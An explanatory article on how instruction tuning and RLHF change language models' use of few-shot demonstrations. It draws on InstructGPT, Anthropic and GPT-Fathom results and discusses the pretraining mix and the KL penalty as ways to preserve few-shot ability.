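# Few-shot performance of language models after instruction and preference tuning

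## Few-shot prompting and the tuning that turns base models into chat models

A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) given the text so far. Developers first train it to predict the next token across a very large body of text, which produces a base model. Most models in products are then trained further, on instructions paired with suitable responses (instruction tuning) and on human judgements about which of several responses is better (preference tuning). The result is a tuned model, also sold as an "instruct" or "chat" model. Both base and tuned models take their task from the prompt, the text that the user supplies. A prompt can describe the task in words, and it can also contain demonstrations, which are worked examples of an input with its correct output. Tuned models are much easier to use without demonstrations,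 but some make worse use of demonstrations than the base models they came from.

### One task, two prompts

Suppose somebody wants to label tweets by sentiment. A zero-shot prompt contains no demonstrations:

```
Give the sentiment of the tweet.

Tweet: The train was an hour late and nobody told us why.
Sentiment:
```

A few-shot prompt, here with three demonstrations, could look like this:

```
Tweet: Finally fixed my bike. Best ride in months.
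Sentiment: Positive

Tweet: My phone died halfway through the interview.
Sentiment: Negative

Tweet: The soup at the new place is wonderful.
Sentiment: Positive

Tweet: The train was an hour late and nobody told us why.
Sentiment:
```

A person would read the first prompt as a request, but a base model only continues the text, and many documents could begin this way. "Negative" is a plausible next word, but so are "Frustrated", "2/10" and a string of hashtags, and after any of them the text might continue with another tweet. The second prompt removes most of this uncertainty because in every example the word after "Sentiment:" is either "Positive" or "Negative", capitalized and followed by a line break. The demonstrations show both what the task is and what an answer looks like, so when they raise a score, it is hard to tell how much each contributed.

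Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, shows what happens without such guidance. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large model from Meta, correctly continues with George W. Bush's name, but then goes on to the governor of Florida, an executive order and some calendar facts about 2009. Tülu 3 405B, a tuned model, gives the name in a full sentence, adds the dates of his two terms and stops.

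### In-context learning and GPT-3

In-context learning means adapting to a task from the prompt alone, with no change to the model's weights. The standard reference, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, a base model with 175 billion parameters. Brown, Mann and colleagues tested it on more than two dozen datasets under three conditions: zero-shot, with only a plain-language instruction; one-shot, with a single demonstration; and few-shot, with as many demonstrations as fitted into the model's 2,048-token window, typically 10 to 100. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) still divides prompting in the same way, though few-shot prompts now usually contain fewer demonstrations. Lambert gives 3 to 8 or more as the usual range in evaluations.

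A model's few-shot score is its result on a task with demonstrations in the prompt. Its gain from demonstrations is that score minus its own zero-shot score on the same task. For GPT-3 the gain varied a great deal from one task to another, as these accuracies (in per cent) from Brown and colleagues show:

| Task | Zero-shot | One-shot | Few-shot | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebQuestions (factual questions) | 14.4 | 25.3 | 41.5 | 27.1 |
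| Natural Questions (factual questions) | 14.6 | 23.0 | 29.9 | 15.3 |
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 76.2 | 72.5 | 86.4 | 10.2 |
| TriviaQA (factual questions) | 64.3 | 68.0 | 71.2 | 6.9 |
| HellaSwag (best ending to a text) | 78.9 | 78.1 | 79.3 | 0.4 |

(The few-shot TriviaQA figure comes from the dataset's own test server, so that gain is approximate.)

The most instructive row is LAMBADA, where the correct completion is always the last word of a sentence. The passage doesn't indicate this, so a base model also assigns probability to longer continuations that are valid English. Brown and colleagues rewrote the task as fill-in-the-blank examples, from which the model could infer that the answer was exactly one word. Several examples raised accuracy by ten points, but a single example lowered it below the zero-shot result. For the smallest model in the series, even the full few-shot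 prompt lowered accuracy by almost 20%. They explain the WebQuestions result similarly. Its questions or the style of its answers may have been unlike GPT-3's training text, so the examples could supply a lot that the model lacked.

The paper showed that a large enough base model can do many tasks from demonstrations alone, sometimes about as well as models trained specifically for the task. The advantage of few-shot over zero-shot prompting also tended to grow with model size. But even with demonstrations, GPT-3 did poorly on ANLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, and on the reading-comprehension sets RACE and QuAC. Brown and colleagues deliberately left open whether the model learns a new task from the prompt or recognises one it met in training. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) treats in-context learning, at its most general, as a form of pattern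 completion, which is compatible with either. The question matters for tuned models because, if demonstrations mostly identify a task the model can already do, a clear instruction might work just as well.

### What each stage of tuning rewards

Instruction tuning, or supervised fine-tuning (SFT), continues the base model's training on pairs of an instruction and a desired response. It uses the same next-token loss as pretraining, but developers normally mask the prompt so that only the response tokens count. The loss rewards high probability on the exact words of a response that a person wrote or another model generated, and it gives no credit for a different answer of equal quality. Behaviour can change quickly. In an exercise that accompanies Lambert's book, a base model with one billion parameters at first rambles and repeats its prompt, but after a few hundred training steps it answers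 the same prompts concisely and then stops.

People often find it easier to compare two responses than to write an ideal one, and preference tuning starts from such comparisons. Raters see a prompt *x* with two responses and choose one; call the winner *y*<sub>w</sub> and the loser *y*<sub>l</sub>. A reward model, usually a language model with a new output layer that produces a single number, learns a score *r* such that

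$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any difference in scores into a probability between 0 and 1. This is the Bradley-Terry model of preference. Training maximises the log of that probability over all the comparisons, so it rewards the reward model for ranking responses as the raters did. Only differences count. Adding the same constant to both scores changes nothing, and a score means something only against other responses to the same prompt.

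Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) then tunes the language model against those scores. The model generates a response to each tuning prompt, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm, often PPO (proximal policy optimisation), makes high-scoring responses more probable. The objective is

$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\; y\sim \pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$$

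Here π<sub>θ</sub> is the model in training, π<sub>ref</sub> is the instruction-tuned model it started from, and *D* is the set of tuning prompts. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the average log-ratio of the probabilities that the two models assign to the responses π<sub>θ</sub> generates, and β sets how strongly moving away from π<sub>ref</sub> is penalized. Training therefore rewards whole responses that raters would probably like and penalizes responses to which the starting model assigns low probability. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for the penalty. The reward model is accurate only on text similar to what it was trained on, and without the penalty the language model can collapse onto a few high-reward answers.

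The KL penalty gives the base model's other abilities, including few-shot use, only limited direct protection. It measures divergence from the instruction-tuned model, so it does nothing to undo what instruction tuning has already changed. It is also averaged over the tuning prompts, so if few of them contain demonstrations, drift on few-shot prompts adds almost nothing to the penalty directly. In practice, the penalty may protect more than this. Lambert describes experiments by Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2026) in which the divergence between the original and the trained model, measured only on prompts from the new task, closely predicted how much performance the model lost on earlier tasks (R² = 0.96).

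Direct preference optimisation (DPO) reaches the same objective without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues start from the fact that the objective above has an exact solution, in which the best model's probability for a response is proportional to π<sub>ref</sub>(*y*|*x*) exp(*r*(*x*,*y*)/β). Solving for *r* gives β times the log-ratio of the two models' probabilities, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term is the same for both responses in a comparison, so it cancels in the Bradley-Terry formula and leaves a loss on the language model itself:

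$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

The training signal rewards the model for raising the probability of the chosen response, relative to the reference model, more than that of the rejected one. Pairs that the model still ranks incorrectly get more weight, and Rafailov and colleagues found that the model could degenerate without this weighting. The KL constraint enters through π<sub>ref</sub>, as *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) notes, rather than through an explicit penalty term.

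### Two ways to score an answer

Whether tuning seems to help or hurt depends partly on how a benchmark scores the model's output. In likelihood scoring, the tester supplies the candidate answers, computes the probability of each one given the prompt, and takes the most probable as the model's choice. Brown and colleagues did this for multiple-choice tasks, and for most of them they compared the probability per token to avoid penalizing long answers for their length. In generation scoring, the model writes its own answer, and the tester compares it with the reference answer by exact match or a measure of overlap. This usually requires a parser, a rule for finding the answer in the model's text.

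Likelihood scoring and generation scoring can give different results for the same model on the same prompt. Suppose that after "Sentiment:" a tuned model gives probability 0.80 to "The" (the start of "The sentiment of this tweet is negative"), 0.15 to "Negative" and 0.01 to "Positive". These numbers are invented, but the situation is common. Likelihood scoring compares 0.15 with 0.01 and marks the model right. Generation scoring with a strict match will most likely mark it wrong, because the model will probably write a full sentence instead of just the label. A parser that searches the whole response for a label would mark it right.

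Lambert writes that likelihood scoring is more common for models that have only been pretrained, which lack the question-and-answer format that exact match requires, while exact match is standard after tuning. He adds that answers that don't follow the format of a few-shot prompt count as wrong, and that some choices of prompt format can lower a score from 60% to nearly zero. The published scores of a base model and its tuned version may therefore come from different procedures, so the gap between them can't be taken as a change in the model until someone tests both the same way.

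### Why tuning might change few-shot use

Pretraining gives a model constant practice at picking up patterns. Brown and colleagues point out that a single training sequence sometimes repeats the same sub-task, as in a list of sums or translated words. Every token counts towards the loss, so the model can lower its loss by using earlier repetitions to predict later ones. A typical tuning prompt, by contrast, is what a user of a chat product would type, a single request with no worked examples and so no pattern to pick up. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* credits RLHF with improving zero-shot ability in particular, as one would expect from practice on single requests.

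InstructGPT, the best-documented early case, is less clear-cut. OpenAI made it by tuning GPT-3 and reported losses on some public benchmarks. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes the tuning data, which included few-shot prompts in the instruction-tuning stage. Labelers (the contractors who wrote and rated the data) wrote an instruction, such as giving the sentiment of a tweet, along with several query-response pairs, and the researchers turned each pair into a training example with the other pairs as context. Labelers wrote 11,295 of the roughly 12,700 training prompts at this stage, and their prompts had a median length of 324 tokens. The reinforcement-learning stage used 31,144 prompts, all from customers, with a median length of 62 tokens, which is enough for a few short demonstrations at most. InstructGPT was therefore trained on demonstrations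 early in its tuning and probably on far fewer later, so a complete absence of few-shot prompts cannot explain its losses.

The types of tasks also changed. Open-ended generation made up 45.6% of uses in the prompts for the reward model and classification made up 3.5%, whereas few-shot benchmarks focus heavily on classification and short factual answers.

The form of the rewarded answer also matters. The guidelines for labelers recognised that a user may specify a task through examples, such as film reviews with their sentiments. But for borderline cases, the guiding question was which output the labeler would rather receive "from a customer assistant who is trying to help you". A helpful assistant tends to answer in sentences and may explain itself, which is wrong after three demonstrations that each end in one word. A model can make this mistake even if it has identified the pattern correctly.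 Tuned models also normally receive their input inside a chat template, the special tokens and role labels that wrap each turn, which a plain list of tweets and labels lacks.

When a tuned model has a lower few-shot score than its base model, the cause could be a weaker ability to infer a task from demonstrations, a habit of answering in another form, or a prompt or parser that suits the base model better. The score alone is not enough to tell which.

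## Few-shot score and gain from examples in the InstructGPT tests

Tuning can lower a model's few-shot score or its gain from demonstrations, and people call either one a loss of few-shot performance. With *S*(*k*) for the score with *k* demonstrations, the gain is

$$G(k) = S(k) - S(0)$$

If tuning changes the few-shot score by Δ*S*(*k*) and the zero-shot score by Δ*S*(0), it changes the gain by Δ*S*(*k*) − Δ*S*(0). The gain can therefore shrink even when both scores improve, if the zero-shot score improves more, and grow even when both drop, if the zero-shot score drops more. Because scores also have a maximum, a model that already answers 95% of questions correctly without demonstrations can gain at most five points from them.

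*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports OpenAI's tests of GPT-3 with 6 billion parameters on SST, a set of film-review snippets to label as positive or negative. The model scored 61.6% without demonstrations and 93.0% with fifteen. After instruction tuning, it scored 88.8% and 93.3%. The gain from demonstrations fell from 31.4 points to 4.5 because the score without them rose by 27.2 points, while the score with them barely changed.

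The gain from examples is a more natural measure of in-context learning for base models than for tuned ones. Brown and colleagues found that demonstrations helped larger GPT-3 models more, and took this as a sign that larger models are better at in-context learning. That reading is reasonable when zero-shot and few-shot scores both rise and none of the models has been trained specifically for zero-shot use. Tuning trains models for zero-shot use, so a smaller gain afterwards doesn't necessarily mean worse in-context learning.

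### How OpenAI ran the tests

OpenAI compared base GPT-3 with three tuned versions, each at 1.3B, 6B and 175B parameters. The SFT model had instruction tuning only. The PPO model had reinforcement learning against a reward model, and the PPO-ptx model combined this with next-token training on pretraining text. OpenAI normally uses "InstructGPT" to mean the PPO-ptx version.

OpenAI started reinforcement learning for PPO and PPO-ptx from a different model than the SFT model in the tests. The tested SFT model had 16 epochs of training (passes through the data), while the starting model had only two, with 10% pretraining data mixed in. The difference between an SFT score and a PPO score therefore reflects this difference in earlier training as well as reinforcement learning.

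All the prompts were plain text. A DROP prompt, for example, opened with "Answer each question using information in the preceding passage", gave a labeled passage and question, and ended with "Answer:". Few-shot demonstrations had the same layout as the final query. The reading-comprehension tests SQuADv2 and DROP had four extra passages with questions, and QuAC, where the questions about a passage follow on from each other as in a conversation, had two. The other tasks had 15 demonstrations each.

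HellaSwag, SST and RTE (which tests whether a statement follows from a passage) used likelihood scoring. On the other five tasks the model wrote an answer, which OpenAI cut off at the first line break. WSC, in which the model identifies the noun a pronoun refers to, used a simple text match to mark answers right or wrong. The reading-comprehension tasks used F1, which combines the share of the model's words that appear in the reference answer with the share of the reference answer that the model reproduced. Extra words lower the F1 score. If the reference is "25 to 44" and the model writes a twelve-word sentence containing those three words, it scores 40 out of 100. The translation task used BLEU, a measure of overlap with a reference translation.

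The zero-shot prompts for SQuADv2 and QuAC may not have been truly zero-shot. Both prompt formats have room for a variable number of earlier question-answer pairs about the same passage, so a prompt with no extra passages could still show the model several correct answers. DROP's format has only one question per passage, so its zero-shot scores don't have this problem, which may be one reason its gains are the largest.

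The table gives the results for the 175B models. Each cell has the zero-shot score, the few-shot score and, in brackets, the gain. (OpenAI also tested summarisation but didn't report separate zero-shot and few-shot scores for it.)

| Task | GPT-3 | SFT | PPO | PPO-ptx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 (F1) | 64.30 → 69.75 (+5.45) | 57.67 → 65.90 (+8.23) | 43.68 → 51.95 (+8.27) | 59.85 → 69.93 (+10.08) |
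| DROP (F1) | 27.53 → 35.27 (+7.74) | 15.79 → 35.85 (+20.06) | 13.08 → 27.78 (+14.70) | 15.23 → 33.34 (+18.11) |
| French to English (BLEU) | 38.92 → 39.93 (+1.01) | 36.90 → 35.07 (−1.83) | 24.16 → 26.58 (+2.42) | 34.28 → 36.76 (+2.48) |
| QuAC (F1) | 42.55 → 45.38 (+2.83) | 45.22 → 48.77 (+3.55) | 34.52 → 36.00 (+1.48) | 41.60 → 46.99 (+5.39) |
| WSC (accuracy, %) | 74.0 → 79.8 (+5.8) | 65.4 → 77.9 (+12.5) | 68.3 → 65.4 (−2.9) | 73.1 → 78.8 (+5.7) |
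| HellaSwag (accuracy, %) | 78.1 → 79.1 (+1.0) | 75.3 → 74.1 (−1.2) | 74.3 → 75.9 (+1.6) | 80.7 → 82.0 (+1.3) |
| RTE (accuracy, %) | 56.3 → 61.4 (+5.1) | 57.0 → 70.0 (+13.0) | 70.4 → 71.1 (+0.7) | 66.8 → 76.5 (+9.7) |
| SST (accuracy, %) | 89.8 → 94.4 (+4.6) | 90.7 → 93.6 (+2.9) | 92.0 → 94.4 (+2.4) | 90.0 → 93.8 (+3.8) |

### Lower scores with larger gains

On SQuADv2, DROP and translation, the PPO model gained more from examples than GPT-3 did, but it started much lower and still had a much lower few-shot score. On SQuADv2, its few-shot score was 17.8 points below GPT-3's, while its gain was 8.27 points compared with 5.45. On DROP, its few-shot score was 7.5 points lower and its gain was nearly twice as large. The two measures therefore lead to opposite conclusions about whether tuning improved or worsened the model's use of examples.

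On DROP, the SFT model scored 15.79 without demonstrations, far below GPT-3's 27.53. With four demonstrations it scored 35.85, slightly above GPT-3's score with demonstrations, so the examples were enough to make up for the zero-shot loss from instruction tuning. One would expect this if the model could still work out the answer from the passage, and tuning had mainly changed how it responds when the prompt doesn't show the expected form. For the PPO model, demonstrations recovered only about half of the loss.

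WSC and QuAC are different, because on both of them the PPO model had a lower few-shot score and a smaller gain than GPT-3. On WSC, demonstrations even seem to have hurt the PPO model, which got three fewer questions right with them than without, while GPT-3 got six more. WSC has only 104 questions, so a drop of three could easily be chance. The 15-question difference between the two models' few-shot scores is probably not chance, because it is more than twice its standard error (treating the two models' errors as independent). QuAC is the stronger counterexample because it has more than 7,000 questions. The PPO model's few-shot score there was 9.4 points lower than GPT-3's, and its gain was roughly half as large.

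On RTE, the PPO model beat GPT-3 by 9.7 points with demonstrations and by 14.1 without them. Because its lead was larger without demonstrations, it gained only 0.7 points from them, compared with 5.1 for GPT-3. On SST, the two models had the same few-shot score, and the PPO model gained less only because its zero-shot score was higher.

Across all eight tasks and three model sizes, the PPO model gained less from examples than GPT-3 did in 13 comparisons and more in 11. This nearly even split gives little support to the idea that this kind of tuning generally makes examples less useful.

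The few-shot scores split more clearly by scoring method. At 175B, the PPO model scored 7 to 18 points lower than GPT-3 on all five tasks that required a written answer. On the three likelihood-scored tasks, it lost 3 points on HellaSwag, matched GPT-3 on SST and gained almost 10 points on RTE. The two groups of tasks also require different skills, so this doesn't prove that the form of the answers caused the losses, but it is a reason to be careful about attributing them to a weaker grasp of the task.

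### OpenAI's summary and its own table

OpenAI's researchers wrote in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* that the PPO model without the pretraining mix had regressions on many datasets, "particularly in the few-shot setting". The changes from GPT-3 to PPO on the three tasks that they discuss most give a different impression. Each cell has the zero-shot change followed by the few-shot change, in points:

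| Task | 1.3B | 6B | 175B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 | −6.6 / −10.8 | −11.2 / −10.0 | −20.6 / −17.8 |
| DROP | −3.0 / −3.8 | −7.6 / −3.0 | −14.5 / −7.5 |
| French to English | −10.8 / −9.7 | −9.8 / −5.5 | −14.8 / −13.4 |

At 6B and 175B, scores on all three tasks fell more without demonstrations than with them. The description holds only for the smallest model, and only on SQuADv2 and DROP.

A count of regressions across all eight tasks supports the statement better. The 6B PPO model scored below GPT-3 on all eight tasks with demonstrations and on five without them. At 1.3B and 175B, the PPO models scored lower on six tasks in both conditions. The average change at 175B was slightly worse with demonstrations (−7.0 points) than without (−6.4), but an average of accuracy, F1 and BLEU doesn't mean much, and leaving out WSC, which has 104 questions, reverses the order. The statement therefore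 describes the 6B model fairly well, but the evidence for the 175B model is at best mixed.

OpenAI's researchers also wrote that the PPO-ptx model "still lags behind GPT-3 on DROP, SQuADv2, and translation". This is true of DROP and translation both with and without demonstrations. On SQuADv2 at 175B it is true only without demonstrations, where PPO-ptx scored 59.85 and GPT-3 scored 64.30. With four extra passages, the models scored about the same, at 69.93 and 69.75. PPO-ptx's deficit on DROP also shrank, from 12.3 points without demonstrations to 1.9 with them.

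The large few-shot deficits in the InstructGPT tests belong to the PPO model, which OpenAI trained without the pretraining mix. In the few-shot condition, the 175B PPO-ptx model trailed GPT-3 by at most 3.2 points, in translation, and it was ahead on HellaSwag, RTE, QuAC and, barely, SQuADv2. A customer with a working few-shot prompt for one of these tasks would have lost little by switching to PPO-ptx. A customer with a zero-shot reading-comprehension prompt would have lost more, which is odd because the model was meant to work without examples.

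### What the raters preferred

OpenAI mainly measured which output its labelers preferred on prompts that customers had submitted. The labelers preferred the 175B InstructGPT model's output to the 175B GPT-3's in 85% (±3) of comparisons, and in 71% (±4) when GPT-3 was given a few-shot prompt.

For the second figure, OpenAI placed the same prefix of demonstrations before every instruction to put GPT-3 into an instruction-following mode. The demonstrations were unrelated to the user's particular task, so this was not a test of few-shot use. Two of the researchers each spent an hour searching for good prefixes, and OpenAI used the one that earned GPT-3 the highest reward-model score. The result therefore compares a tuned model with a base model prompted towards the same behaviour. On the Bradley-Terry scale, which converts preference rates to differences in log-odds, InstructGPT's 85% preference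 rate against GPT-3 is a lead of about 1.7, and its 71% rate against GPT-3 with the prefix is a lead of about 0.9. By this measure, the prefix closed roughly half of the gap between GPT-3 and InstructGPT, and RLHF accounted for the rest.

Those prompts came from people who were using early InstructGPT models, which probably put GPT-3 at a disadvantage. OpenAI therefore repeated the comparison with prompts written for GPT-3. The results didn't change significantly, although PPO-ptx did slightly worse at the larger model sizes. Several of the illustrative examples of these prompts contain demonstrations, such as a "tweet sentiment classifier" with two labelled tweets before the one to label. This comparison is the closest that *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* comes to a human evaluation of few-shot prompts, but OpenAI didn't report separate results for the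 prompts with demonstrations.

Labelers can prefer a model that scores lower on a benchmark. They preferred the 1.3B InstructGPT model to the 175B GPT-3, which is more than a hundred times its size, but with demonstrations the InstructGPT model scored 23.89 on DROP and GPT-3 scored 35.27. The smaller model could therefore be the right choice for answering ordinary requests, and GPT-3 for a few-shot extraction job.

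### Anthropic's results by model size

Anthropic published a similar comparison a month after OpenAI, with more favorable results. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) tested RLHF models of several sizes, up to 52B, with and without demonstrations. They averaged accuracy over seven benchmarks: MMLU (exam questions in many subjects), LAMBADA, HellaSwag, OpenBookQA, the easy and challenge sets of ARC (school science questions), and TriviaQA. The small models scored worse after RLHF, a loss the researchers call severe "alignment taxes". The 13B and 52B RLHF models scored higher than the base models zero-shot and the same few-shot.

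The gain from demonstrations shrinks when the zero-shot score rises and the few-shot score stays the same. Anthropic's larger models therefore had a smaller gain with no average loss of few-shot score. On SQuADv2, OpenAI's PPO model had a larger gain but a large loss of few-shot score. Comparing only the gains would rank the two training runs in the wrong order.

In a separate summary, Bai and colleagues write that the larger RLHF models beat the base models on all of these benchmarks except TriviaQA, but they don't distinguish between the two conditions. TriviaQA and LAMBADA, which has one-word answers, are the only two of the seven benchmarks that aren't multiple-choice. The exception for TriviaQA is consistent with the division by scoring method in OpenAI's results, though it is a single task.

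The two companies' results differ on how model size affects these losses. Bai and colleagues expect larger models to be less prone to catastrophic forgetting, the loss of old skills during training on new ones, and warn that studying only small models could be misleading. In OpenAI's tests, however, the 175B PPO model had the largest few-shot losses on SQuADv2, DROP and translation.

Many differences could account for this. OpenAI had a supervised stage before reinforcement learning and used a 6B reward model for every model size. Anthropic trained larger preference models and had no supervised stage apart from context distillation, which trains a model to behave as though a fixed prompt were always present. The choice of tasks must also matter, since five of OpenAI's eight required a written answer and most of Anthropic's didn't. But it can't be the whole explanation, because HellaSwag is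 in both sets, and OpenAI's 175B PPO model lost about three points on it with demonstrations, while Bai and colleagues list no loss on it for their larger models.

Anthropic also managed this without mixing in pretraining data, which OpenAI had found necessary. So at 52B parameters, RLHF did not have to reduce few-shot accuracy on these tests.

### The claim that ChatGPT traded away in-context learning

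Many people know the subject through a stronger claim, that RLHF gave ChatGPT its skill at dialogue at the expense of in-context learning. The best-known source of this claim is *How does GPT Obtain its Ability?*, an essay of 11 December 2022 by Fu, Peng and Khot (2022). They compared successive versions of OpenAI's models, starting with the original GPT-3 of 2020, to infer where the models' abilities came from. The losses of in-context learning they describe come after code-davinci-002, a later model trained on text and code. OpenAI made text-davinci-002 from that model by supervised tuning. Two RLHF models, text-davinci-003 and ChatGPT, followed in November 2022.

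The popular version of the claim simplifies the essay by Fu and colleagues, which attributes the first loss of in-context learning to supervised tuning, in text-davinci-002. They think text-davinci-003, an RLHF model, recovered some of it, perhaps because OpenAI had mixed pretraining text into the tuning as it did for InstructGPT. ChatGPT is the only model they say "seems to have sacrificed nearly all of its in-context learning ability" for the ability to model the dialogue. On this account, RLHF accompanied a partial recovery in text-davinci-003 and a near-total loss in ChatGPT, so it can't be the whole cause of either.

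Fu and colleagues support the part about text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 by citing many papers in which code-davinci-002 had the best benchmark results. *GPT-Fathom* (2023), a later evaluation, found a milder form of the same pattern. On most benchmarks other than coding, the supervised model was slightly worse than code-davinci-002, and text-davinci-003 was comparable or slightly worse. On coding, the tuned models did better than code-davinci-002 with one attempt at each problem and slightly worse with a hundred, which fits Fu and colleagues' view that tuning mostly brings out abilities the base model already has. These results compare the models' scores but don't show how much any of the models gained from demonstrations.

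It is also not quite certain that code-davinci-002 was a base model. Fu and colleagues call it the base model in one passage but say in another that OpenAI had very likely tuned it on instructions too. *GPT-Fathom* treats it as the base model.

There was no comparable measurement for ChatGPT. Fu and colleagues say their comparisons of text-davinci-002, text-davinci-003 and ChatGPT rest on "the collective experiences of the community (not very statistically strict)". The two newest models had been out for less than a month. Fu and colleagues observed only that demonstrations didn't seem to affect ChatGPT as strongly as text-davinci-003. They inferred that ChatGPT had lost nearly all of its ability to learn from examples, and that OpenAI had gained better dialogue in return.

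Fu and colleagues become less cautious about the trade as their essay goes on. They write "seems" when they first make the claim, but state it without qualification in the closing list, under the words "We have concluded". They added answers to common questions, which grade several of their claims as conclusions, hypotheses or educated guesses, but not the trade. Readers repeated the firmer wording. For example, *Reading Notes of How does GPT Obtain its Ability?*, from early 2023, lists the trade under "The authors' conclusion" and omits the remark about community experience.

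*GPT-Fathom* tested two versions of gpt-3.5-turbo, the model behind ChatGPT, after OpenAI made it available to developers. Code-davinci-002 beat both on some reasoning tasks, including LAMBADA and BBH (a collection of hard problems from a larger benchmark). These deficits are evidence that tuning hurt performance on some tasks, but they are far smaller than a loss of nearly all in-context learning.

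The original observation, that examples made little difference to ChatGPT, is about the gain. A small gain could mean that ChatGPT had become bad at using examples, or that it already did the task well without them, as Anthropic's larger models did on average. Telling which was true would have required running ChatGPT and its base model on the same tasks, with and without examples. That was hard in December 2022 because OpenAI did not yet offer ChatGPT through its API.

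## Training methods that preserve few-shot performance

OpenAI continued training on GPT-3's pretraining text during reinforcement learning, which recovered most of the few-shot scores that its PPO model had lost. Other researchers have averaged a model's weights from before and after tuning, which is also meant to preserve what the model could already do. Others have put demonstrations into the tuning data to give the model more practice at using examples.

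### The pretraining mix

PPO-ptx adds one term to the usual RLHF objective. Training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\; y\sim \pi_{RL}}\left[r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi_{RL}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{SFT}(y\mid x)}\right]+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_{pretrain}}\big[\log\pi_{RL}(x)\big]$$

where π<sub>RL</sub> is the model in training and π<sub>SFT</sub> is the instruction-tuned model it started from. The first expectation is the usual objective, the reward model's score minus the KL penalty. The second expectation covers passages of pretraining text, and log π<sub>RL</sub>(*x*) is the log-probability that the model assigns to a whole passage. This is the ordinary next-token objective of pretraining, with γ as its weight. Setting γ to zero gives the plain PPO model.

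In each training step, the model writes responses to a batch of 512 prompts, and the reward model scores them. OpenAI split each batch into eight minibatches of 64. For each minibatch, the training program computes the PPO gradient, the direction in which to change the weights to increase the reward term. It then computes the gradient of the log-probability of some pretraining text, multiplies it by γ, adds it to the PPO gradient and updates the weights using the sum. If a change would raise the reward but make ordinary text much less probable, the second gradient opposes it.

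OpenAI used eight times as many pretraining examples as responses. A full run of 256,000 responses used about two million pretraining examples, which OpenAI drew at random from GPT-3's training data.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports that, on the 1.3B model, a γ of 20 or more reversed the losses on SQuADv2 and DROP, the two test sets OpenAI used for these experiments. The reward model's score fell as γ rose, but human ratings hardly changed. OpenAI chose 27.8 for all three model sizes.

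The amount of pretraining text also mattered. With four pretraining examples per response, the model's loss on pretraining text often rose during training, so the mix did not fully prevent the model from drifting. With 32, early tests gave better human ratings, but training took several times as long. Eight was a compromise that doubled the training time compared with plain PPO. Even so, training the 175B PPO-ptx model took 60 petaflop/s-days, less than 2% of the 3,640 needed to pretrain GPT-3.

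The protection also weakened with longer training. When OpenAI trained 1.3B models on 512,000 responses instead of 256,000, their scores on DROP and SQuADv2 began above GPT-3's and ended slightly below, across three random seeds. A fixed γ therefore doesn't guarantee constant protection, and anyone who extends the reinforcement learning has to check the benchmarks again.

The final scores suggest that mixing pretraining text into PPO helps few-shot performance in particular. On SQuADv2, DROP and QuAC, it improved few-shot scores more than zero-shot scores at all three model sizes. With demonstrations, the 6B model gained 11.4 points on SQuADv2 and 2.3 on DROP, while without them it lost 0.2 and 1.7. Translation was an exception, improving in both conditions. The reading-comprehension results are consistent with pretraining text preserving the model's ability to continue a pattern, but they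 could also reflect a habit of giving short answers.

OpenAI's researchers warn that pretraining text can also bring back behaviour that tuning was meant to remove, and they suggest filtering the text for toxic content or adding synthetic instructions to it.

### Why a stronger KL penalty did not work

A stronger KL penalty did not fully restore the scores on DROP and SQuADv2, and it lowered the reward considerably. OpenAI tested this, again on the 1.3B model, as a simpler alternative to mixing in pretraining updates, because the objective already includes the penalty to keep the model close to its starting point. OpenAI set the pretraining coefficient γ to zero and raised the KL coefficient β as far as 2.0, a hundred times the default.

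In these runs, OpenAI measured the divergence from GPT-3 rather than from the instruction-tuned model. The penalty therefore cannot have failed only because instruction tuning had already damaged the reference model.

A better explanation is that the penalty covers only responses to the tuning prompts, and probably few of those prompts contained demonstrations. The pretraining loss covers every token of a random sample of text, including any lists, tables and question-and-answer pages in it.

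The penalty also does little to discourage the loss of a behaviour. As an invented example, suppose the reference model answers a question with a bare label 10% of the time and with a sentence 90% of the time, and tuning removes the bare label altogether. The tuned model writes only sentences, for which the log-ratio is log(1/0.9), so the divergence on this choice is about 0.105, the most that suppressing the label can produce. At OpenAI's default β of 0.02, this lowers the reward by about 0.002. The pretraining loss averages over the pretraining text instead of the model's own output. If a bare label comes next in a tenth of similar passages, each of those passages adds minus the log of the label's probability to the loss, and this term grows without limit as the probability approaches zero.

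Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal's finding that divergence on new-task prompts predicts forgetting is compatible with OpenAI's result. Divergence may be a good measure of how much a model has forgotten even if penalizing it is a poor way to reverse the forgetting. OpenAI applied the penalty after instruction tuning, and it pulled the model's answers to customer prompts back towards GPT-3's without directly training the model on anything else.

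OpenAI kept the penalty alongside the pretraining mix because the two serve different purposes. With the mix in place, human ratings were best when the penalty coefficient β was about 0.01 to 0.02, and poor when it was 0 or 2.

### Averaging the weights before and after RLHF

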